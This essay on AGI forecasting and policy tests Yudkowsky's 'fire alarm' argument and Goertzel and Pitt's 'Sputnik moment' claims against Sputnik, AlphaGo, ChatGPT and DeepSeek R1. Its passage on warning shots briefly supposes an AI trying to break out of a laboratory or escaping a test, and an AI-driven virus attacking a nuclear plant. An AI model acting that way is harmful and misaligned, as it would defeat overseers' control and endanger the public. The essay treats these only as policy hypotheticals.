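In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that people who wait for a clear signal before acting will wait too long. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. When three students sat together, someone reacted in only three of the eight groups (38%), and the other five groups did nothing even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had been as likely to react as those who were alone, someone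 would have reacted in 98% of the groups.

Yudkowsky thinks this happens because nobody wants to look panicky. Each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only calm faces. A fire alarm fixes this, although it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks no such signal will come for AGI.

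The record of proposed signals supports him. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once thought would show AGI was imminent, including chess, Go, driving and passing a Turing test. People never widely agreed on any of them, and AI achieved them without convincing most people that AGI was close.

Yudkowsky also argues that major inventions often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists. A reader in a 2017 thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, replied that AI has had the opposite problem, because people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Both patterns are possible if forecasters have little to go on. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, where the expected wait is always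 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. The comparison fits only if nobody can see progress, but time horizons and research speed-ups give forecasters some warning, even if they disagree about how much.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts agrees with much of Yudkowsky's essay but not with his account of alarms. He claims, in Grace's (2021) restatement, that no development will make it common knowledge that people can be openly alarmed about AGI without embarrassment. *Beyond fire alarms*, which summarises her reply, explains that alarms also work in other ways, such as by giving a frightened person an excuse to leave without admitting fear, or by providing the authority for a decision to leave. Most of these effects can build up gradually. Each researcher who speaks publicly about the danger makes it a little easier for the next to do so, as does a survey in which AI researchers put the chance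 of human extinction at 5%.

Grace's best evidence is that people have taken great care over other dangers without any single moment when worrying became acceptable. Her examples include climate change, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. They show that people can act without an alarm, but the response to climate change gives little reason to expect that they will act quickly enough.

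Progress may also be too uneven to produce one decisive moment. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI that needs three abilities to reach human level and acquires them one at a time. By the time it has the third, it is already superhuman at the first two. Today's AI looks somewhat like this. It can prove famous theorems but can't reliably tidy a room. People who get used to each new ability as it arrives may never experience the shock that Goertzel had in mind.

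His claim would be well supported if legislators and the public began to expect AGI much sooner within weeks of one event, and still did a year later. A slow drift over many model releases would count against it. To test Yudkowsky's claim, pollsters would also have to ask people what they think everyone else believes. If most people privately expect AGI soon but think their neighbours would laugh at them, they are still in the same position as the people in the smoke-filled room.

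### Whether money would follow, and where it would go

A few dozen rich people and companies can fund a race while the public remains unconvinced. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that no demonstration will cause shared alarm, even if Goertzel is right that one will attract investment. That would be bad, because development would speed up without the alarm that might lead people to restrain it.

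In his blog post, Goertzel expected the right demonstration to attract funding for OpenCog and many other AGI projects in parallel. LessWrong's entry presents the 2011 prediction as a contest between two broad approaches, in which funding would move AGI software ahead of brain simulation. Goertzel already had good reasons to expect software to win. In the first part of a two-part interview, *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011), he was asked about copying a particular person's mind. He answered that no scanner could capture a brain's structure in fine detail in both space and time, but he thought his own plan could produce a human-level machine in about a decade.

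In the second part of Dambrot's interview, Goertzel explained why two celebrated brain simulations were less impressive than they sounded. One, of a small column of cortex, matched the statistics of a real column's inputs and outputs but not its exact responses. The other was as large as a cat's brain, but its connections were random. Software therefore got ahead of brain simulation for reasons that had little to do with a Sputnik moment, and it is still ahead. A demonstration would probably widen the gap.

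The prediction is more interesting for routes whose hazard rates are closer together. The invented rates used earlier were 6% a year for scaled deep learning, 3% for a different learning method and 0.3% for brain emulation. At those rates, the different method has a 32% chance of being the first to succeed, however long that takes. If a convincing demonstration attracts new money that triples the method's rate to 9% without affecting the others, its chance of being first rises to 59%. If investors instead conclude that AGI in general is close, and their money triples all three rates, the chance stays at 32%.

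The boom in language models drew most investment to those models, but it also helped people such as Sutskever, LeCun and Silver raise billions for other methods. More funding may help less than Goertzel hoped, since respondents to his 2009 survey doubted that a lack of money was the main obstacle.

AI investment was already growing quickly, so a test of the claim that money follows a demonstration should compare investment and hiring in the year afterward with the trend before it. Testing the claim about rivals requires breaking those figures down by method. That claim would fail if other methods kept their share of new money and researchers, or if the demonstrated method got the money but progressed no faster than before.

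### Why Goertzel and Pitt think bans would fail

Goertzel and Pitt consider a ban after the Sputnik moment and a ban before it.

After a first convincing demonstration, some countries might ban AGI research, but others would carry on because the benefits would be so obvious. Countries find it hard to agree even about nuclear weapons and pollution. While politicians negotiated, the countries still doing research would gain a growing advantage, which would put pressure on the rest. Cheating would be easy because AGI research, unlike a nuclear test, has no physical effects that other countries can detect from far away. Goertzel and Pitt add that a failed ban could do more harm than good, because it would slow AGI down somewhat but push the research into "rogue nations", which might care less about ethics.

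Before a first convincing demonstration of AGI, governments would struggle to decide what to ban. Ordinary AI already makes money in nearly every industry, and nobody can draw a clear line between it and early AGI. Goertzel and Pitt ask how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or cleaning robot would have to be before it became illegal, and cite a workshop where a dozen AGI experts failed to agree on definitive tests. Enforcing a ban would also be hopeless, because inspectors would have to catch a hedge fund's programmer replacing an approved statistical formula with machine learning. If one country slowed down, others would probably speed up to profit from it.

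They can think of few cases in which rich countries slowed a useful technology because of speculative long-term risks. Nuclear power comes closest, but it is a single industry and easy to define. They also consider its economic benefit modest and its dangers immediate.

If they are right in both cases, the Sputnik moment makes little difference to bans, which would fail before or after it. In the more dramatic version in LessWrong's entry, the moment itself makes regulation futile or dangerous. The 2012 paper supports that version less well, since it describes no period in which a ban would have worked. The moment could still matter for milder measures, such as safety tests, which governments might find easier to agree on before the race speeds up.

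Some of the reasoning is also out of date. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt could imagine AGI emerging from a modest project like their own, which a government could easily hide. Scaled deep learning needs enormous data centres and chips that very few companies can make, so inspectors could count the hardware. Laws can also regulate AI models without defining AGI. The European Union's AI Act uses a crude threshold, placing extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Whether a ban could work therefore depends partly on which route produces the demonstration. If a small team did it on ordinary computers, most of the 2012 argument would apply again.

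### The exception

Goertzel and Pitt allow that an international ban might be feasible if the moment turned out to be "largely illusory". In that case, the demonstration would convince everyone, but researchers would then hit severe technical obstacles, and countries would have time to negotiate a system of treaties like the one for nuclear weapons.

This exception can apply even without severe obstacles, because AGI might still take a few years to arrive after a convincing demonstration. Suppose it then has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Countries signed the treaty that protects the ozone layer about two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. If an AGI treaty took as long, there would be an 81% chance of signing it before AGI arrived. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came 23 years after the first bomb, and an AGI treaty that took that long would have a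 9% chance of coming first. If AGI has a 40% chance of arriving each year, the chance for a two-year treaty falls to 36%.

Whether a treaty begun after the demonstration would be too late depends on when AGI arrives, and Goertzel (2007) said that it is much harder to predict when something will happen than what will happen. Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's dates has good reason to think the treaty would be too late, while someone who expects AGI in 2050 does not.

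### Building AGI early to make it safer

LessWrong's entry says the argument leads to more work on safety before the moment arrives, but Goertzel and Pitt want researchers to develop AGI and the theory of its ethics together, starting as soon as possible. They reason that the same ideas for AGI would take longer to develop on the computers of 2012 than on the faster ones of 2022. Early development would therefore be gradual, and researchers could revise their ethical theories as they learned from each system. If serious work began later, people who cared less about ethics could use powerful hardware to rush ahead.

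Researchers do learn things from real systems that they couldn't have worked out in advance. But early work on AGI also produces better methods, which can still be used when faster computers arrive, and it could make the Sputnik moment come sooner. One commenter on Goertzel's 2010 post was glad Goertzel lacked the money, because nobody had worked out how to make such a system safe. Goertzel replied that theorists who didn't build anything had made no progress on safety. The computers that he and Pitt wanted to get ahead of now exist, so their argument gives much less reason to hurry.

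They also expected exciting AGI results to bring more money for work on AGI ethics. If so, a demonstration would help people working on safety as well as those racing to build AGI, though not necessarily equally.

### Whether a frightening demonstration would help regulators

Goertzel and Pitt picture a demonstration that makes AGI look useful. Others expect a frightening event to make strict rules possible for the first time. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* calls such an event a warning shot and gives the example of an AI that tries to break out of a laboratory. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests an "AI Chernobyl", such as an attack on a nuclear power station by a virus that uses AI, but warns that a global catastrophe could come without a smaller one first.

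Disasters have changed the law before. In 1962 an American bill to tighten the rules on medicines was making little progress in Congress when the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress passed a stronger version within months. The senator behind the bill had been investigating the drug industry for years, so lawmakers already had a bill to strengthen.

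An AI disaster would be harder to use in this way. Thalidomide gave no country a reason to sell more of the drug, but a government that saw a rival's AI do something terrifying might decide it needed a similar AI. The event might also be ambiguous. If an AI escaped from a test, its developer could call that a software fault, and officials might look to each other to see whether anyone else was worried.

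Governments could reduce the ambiguity by agreeing in advance on what would count as a warning. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would show AGI is getting closer. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this works only if there is ample time between these achievements and AGI. Grace raises the possibility of building fire alarms deliberately, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that people leave when an alarm sounds partly because schools have drilled them to. Governments could similarly drill officials on what to do in the first month after a warning.

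Goertzel and Pitt's claim about bans would be seriously weakened if, after a frightening or impressive demonstration, the United States and China both accepted inspections and their largest AI projects actually stopped. It would gain support if governments held summits and increased their own AI budgets in the same year. Goertzel and Pitt also warn that a failed ban can be worse than none. That warning would gain support if countries signed a treaty and secretly broke it, and the secret projects were run less carefully than the ones the treaty had closed.

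## What past demonstrations did

The launch of Sputnik in 1957 is the natural first test of Goertzel's four claims. People have since called AlphaGo's victory at Go in 2016 and DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025 "Sputnik moments". ChatGPT and the results of autumn 2026 could also qualify.

### Sputnik

The popular claims that Sputnik took America by surprise and panicked the public are largely wrong, and the claim that it led the government to pour money into science is exaggerated.

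American officials knew a Soviet satellite launch was coming. In December 1955, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could launch one by 1958, according to Voice of America. In June 1957, the CIA reported that a launch was imminent.

Most of the public knew much less but stayed fairly calm. International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958) collects polls from the time. Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. Afterwards, Gallup found that only about half were surprised, and 60% of a sample in Washington and Chicago expected the United States to make the next great advance. In another poll, 13% thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was level or ahead.

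Some sources describe more fear. A US Information Agency report from less than two weeks after the launch found "near-hysteria", according to a summary published by NASA, and *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears* describes the sense of danger as widespread but not universal. The polls are better evidence about the public than the agency's report, which was a hurried, informal analysis. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski, quoted in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, blames the crisis on "elite voices", mainly politicians and journalists. Some were sincerely worried, while others saw a chance to attack President Eisenhower. The defence industry and scientists saw a chance to get more government money.

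According to the 1958 seminar, the politicians also overestimated the public's concern, because they judged it by the amount of news coverage. A demonstration can therefore change policy without alarming most people, if politicians believe the public is alarmed.

Spending jumped after the launch, but it had already been rising quickly for years. The table uses budget figures from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, and the NSF's series on all federal research and development. Fiscal years then began the previous July, so fiscal 1957 ended before the launch and fiscal 1959 was the first full budget year after it.

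| Fiscal year | Federal research and development | Change on the year before | NSF's own budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | $3.0 billion | +18% | $16 million |
| 1957 | $3.9 billion | +32% | $39 million |
| 1958 | $4.6 billion | +16% | $50 million |
| 1959 | $6.7 billion | +46% | $133 million |
| 1960 | $7.6 billion | +13% | $159 million |

From 1955 to 1958 federal research spending grew by about 22% a year. If that trend had continued, spending would have reached $5.6 billion in 1959. Actual spending that year was about 20% higher, but it was less than 3% above the trend by 1962 and below it by 1964. On this reckoning, Sputnik brought forward spending that would have happened anyway. The effect may have been larger, because growth of 22% a year couldn't have lasted and might have slowed sooner without Sputnik. Spending peaked in 1967 and was still slightly below that peak five years later.

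Much of the growth also had other causes. Spending on missiles had already risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957. The Gaither Committee, which Eisenhower appointed six months before the launch, recommended another $3–5 billion a year for defence just as the crisis began, and Eisenhower conceded about $2 billion. In 1961, after the first Soviet manned flight, President Kennedy decided to send people to the Moon, and that decision contributed a great deal to the later boom in civilian research.

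The laws and institutions lasted longer than the surge. In 1958 Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and better teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Eisenhower's officials had begun planning more support for science teaching before Sputnik, but the launch made the act far easier to pass. The government also set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which later paid for much of the early research on AI.

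### AlphaGo and China's plan

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, about ten years earlier than experts had expected. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who had advised on the plan called the match a "Sputnik moment". Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* also cites two advisers, but both accounts rely on the same New York Times report, so they are one piece of evidence.

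The timing partly supports the professors. Chinese leaders had approved the drafting of a new AI plan by July 2016, four months after the match, according to The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018). But the head of the search company Baidu had already proposed a large state programme for AI in 2015. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) dates China's plan for intelligent robots to 27 April 2016. That was only six weeks after the match, probably too soon for AlphaGo to have inspired it. The government left AI off its list of 15 scientific megaprojects that summer and added it only in 2017. By then the Obama administration had published its own AI plans, which Chinese officials studied closely. AlphaGo probably sped up a plan that China would have written anyway.

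Private investment in Chinese AI also boomed, but only briefly. *Tracking AI Investment*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that investment in privately held Chinese AI companies roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017, then fell back to near its 2015 level. Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, which draws on the same data, puts the 2019 total at $5.4 billion, still 71% above 2015. American investment grew by 194% over those four years, although American politicians had not treated AlphaGo as a national humiliation.

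Sources differ on when the boom ended. The South China Morning Post's *China’s AI start-ups are closing more funding deals* (2020) also puts the peak in 2017 and quotes an investor who sensed a bubble by late 2018. But PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026), which counts only venture capital, shows investment rising until 2018 and reaching a higher peak in 2021. Chinese technology companies in general were attracting more money at the time, so it is hard to say how much the Go match contributed to the boom.

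### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million users. The model behind it was only a modest improvement on ones that programmers could already use, but ChatGPT let anybody try it.

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. They may have been worried about jobs or fake videos rather than expecting AGI soon. But AI researchers did forecast earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after ChatGPT's release.

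After ChatGPT's release, investors at first moved money within AI more than they added to it. Stanford University's *AI Index* estimates that private investment in generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from about $3 billion in 2022 to $25 billion in 2023 and $34 billion in 2024. But total private investment in AI fell from $103 billion in 2022 to $96 billion in 2023. Rising interest rates were hurting all kinds of start-ups, so the total might have fallen further without ChatGPT.

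These figures leave out the largest sums. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence*, which tracks a similar series, notes that such data exclude what public companies spend on their own research and data centres. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $150 billion a year on buildings and equipment in 2022 and 2023, roughly $230 billion in 2024 and around $400 billion in 2025. Some of that went on warehouses and ordinary computing, but most of the increase was for AI. These companies' spending therefore did not rise sharply until more than a year after the demonstration.

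ChatGPT wasn't the only reason investors put money into AI. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and AI image generators had already drawn investors' attention in the summer of 2022. Sales later became a separate reason to invest. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were earning so much that investors no longer needed a demonstration to know that people would pay for AI.

### DeepSeek's R1

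On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at the time and that anyone could download. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". DeepSeek also reported very low training costs. On 27 January NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion of its market value because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips.

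Goertzel expected a demonstration to attract money, but R1 at first drove some away. By the summer, NVIDIA's shares had passed their earlier peak, and the big American companies went on building data centres. They had mostly made those plans already. Microsoft had said early in January that it would spend $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year, and OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion programme the day after R1 came out, before the markets had reacted to it.

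Venture funding for Chinese AI companies hardly changed after R1. PitchBook recorded $11.0 billion in 2024 and $10.5 billion in 2025, though the number of deals rose from 917 to 1,013. These figures exclude spending by established companies such as Alibaba, which promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. R1 may have encouraged that decision, but Alibaba also had a growing cloud business to supply. The clearest change was in people's opinion of Chinese companies, which many Americans had thought were much further behind.

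### The autumn of 2026

The mathematics results of September to November 2026 and METR's report on Anthropic are too recent for us to compare investment before and after them. The trend was already extremely steep. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue in September at around $65 billion a year, while even *AI 2027* had expected only $38 billion for the largest AI company. If investment doubles in 2027, that alone won't show that the proofs or the report had any effect.

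METR's report quickly led some people who follow AI closely to bring their forecast dates forward. Mowshowitz thinks many of them were correcting a mistake they should have noticed months earlier. He asks why it took "three people from METR" to convince them of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress.

One possible explanation is that people easily dismiss a company's statement about itself as marketing, while a report by outsiders gives them a respectable reason to say what they already suspected. That would be a small example of the gradual alarms Grace describes. Or the forecasters may have learned something new, because METR had seen internal data that they hadn't. Either way, these people were already paying attention. Nobody will be able to tell until late 2027 whether legislators and the public have changed their minds for good.

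### Whether the money went to one route

AlphaGo combined neural networks, reinforcement learning and a search through possible moves. CSET found that Chinese investors favoured transport, security and leisure. Security and biometrics, which includes facial recognition, received 13% of the disclosed investment in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2019. Deep learning was useful in all these areas, but they owed little to AlphaGo. Investors seem to have taken AlphaGo as a sign that AI in general was promising, and then backed products that would sell rather than the method it had demonstrated.

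ChatGPT did more to draw researchers to the method behind it. Movva and colleagues (2024) examined 16,979 papers in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* and found that about half of the lead authors in 2023 were newcomers from outside the study of language processing. Many researchers had evidently changed subject. The newcomers also brought new questions, such as how language models affect society, so a field can become more varied as it takes in a large share of researchers.

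The narrowing had begun well before ChatGPT. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that the range of topics in AI papers had stopped growing in the later 2010s. Companies worked on a narrower range than universities and concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power. Their papers were more influential. This fits a slower version of Goertzel's claim, in which a long run of successes, starting with image recognition in 2012, gradually draws researchers towards one method.

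Rival methods nevertheless have more funding than ever. Sutskever's SSI, LeCun's AMI Labs and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence have raised about $9 billion, nearly all of it since the start of 2025. That is less than a quarter of the $40 billion round that OpenAI alone announced in March 2025. SSI raised most of the $9 billion and hasn't said how different its method is. Without SSI, the total is about $2 billion, or 5% of OpenAI's round.

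All three founders became famous through deep learning, so investors may be backing the people more than their methods. The rivals' funding has probably grown, even as their share of total funding has shrunk. For forecasting, the amount matters more than the share, because a richer competitor doesn't much slow a research group that has enough chips and staff, unless the competitor hires that staff away.

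Goertzel's original prediction concerned brain simulation. The budget of the US government's BRAIN Initiative, which funds new tools for studying the brain, fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025, mainly because a special fund Congress had created in 2016 was running down. The fall is therefore weak evidence of the shift he predicted, and the initiative doesn't aim at emulation anyway. Brain emulation was already far behind before ChatGPT, and there is no good evidence that ChatGPT slowed it.

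### Whether regulation became futile

Sputnik helped establish that satellites may fly over other countries, because no country protested when it passed overhead. This pleased Eisenhower, who wanted satellites to photograph the Soviet Union. In 1967, during the race to the Moon, the two superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. They could agree on this partly because neither had much use for such weapons. Rival countries would find it harder to agree to limit a kind of AI that they both badly want.

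ChatGPT led to both regulation and competition. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company paused. European legislators, who had been working on the AI Act since 2021, strengthened its rules for general-purpose models, and those rules began to apply in August 2025. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, and the Chinese model R1 can't have been the reason because it came out the same day.

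American states have since passed laws of their own, while the proposals to stop development remain proposals.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
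| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in Congress in September 2026, not law | Would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed warning traits, and pause advanced development |
| Ban on AI that builds better AI | Representative Greg Casar's priority for the next Congress | Would be narrower than the act above, which he introduced with Senator Bernie Sanders |

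Paul Christiano's call for a pause, after METR's report, and another by Sanders in early December have no legal force either.

All three state laws came after ChatGPT, so a demonstration doesn't make every kind of regulation futile. But the laws require companies to disclose what they are doing and let others check it, and none limits how powerful a model may be. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that a ban can be enforced, which remains untested because no country has yet banned AGI research. A bill that failed to pass wouldn't test it either, since it would show only that bans are unpopular or that companies lobby well.

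### How well the four claims hold up

People call a demonstration a Sputnik moment because a strong reaction followed, so a list of Sputnik moments leaves out demonstrations that led to little. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in front of a huge audience. IBM retired the machine, and no race to build AGI began. One such exception is enough to refute the claim that money always follows a demonstration, but a few hand-picked cases can't show how often it does.

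Past demonstrations give limited support to the claim about recognition. Only ChatGPT was followed by a measured, lasting change in public opinion, and that change was in how worried people were about AI. But the public may matter less than Goertzel assumed. American politicians acted on Sputnik while most voters were fairly relaxed about it, and China's leaders could respond to AlphaGo whether or not it impressed the public.

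Investment sometimes rises after a demonstration. The evidence for this is good for ChatGPT and fair for Sputnik, after which funding rose temporarily by perhaps 20% over the existing trend. It is doubtful for AlphaGo and poor for R1. In both of the stronger cases, somebody was ready to spend the money. After Sputnik, critics already had missile and education programmes waiting for funds, and ChatGPT's owner had a product to sell. A demonstration without a waiting programme or a product, such as Goertzel's virtual toddler, might attract much less. Sarma and colleagues treat investment as useful evidence about timelines because investors risk their own money. It is weaker evidence when investors are reacting to the same demonstration as everyone else.

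The claim that funding concentrates on the demonstrated route is partly right for ChatGPT and wrong for AlphaGo. Nothing in these cases suggests that a boom deprives other routes of funding, although it may draw researchers away from them.

The broad claim about regulation is false, since governments passed more rules after ChatGPT than before it. The narrower claim about bans remains untested. The closest evidence is the failed request for a six-month pause, but that pause would have been voluntary, so its failure is weak evidence about a law enforced by inspectors.

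All four verdicts are also limited because Goertzel's definition requires convincing most governments that AGI is a few years away, and none of these events did that. If governments believed this, they might spend far more than they did after Sputnik or accept restrictions they now reject.
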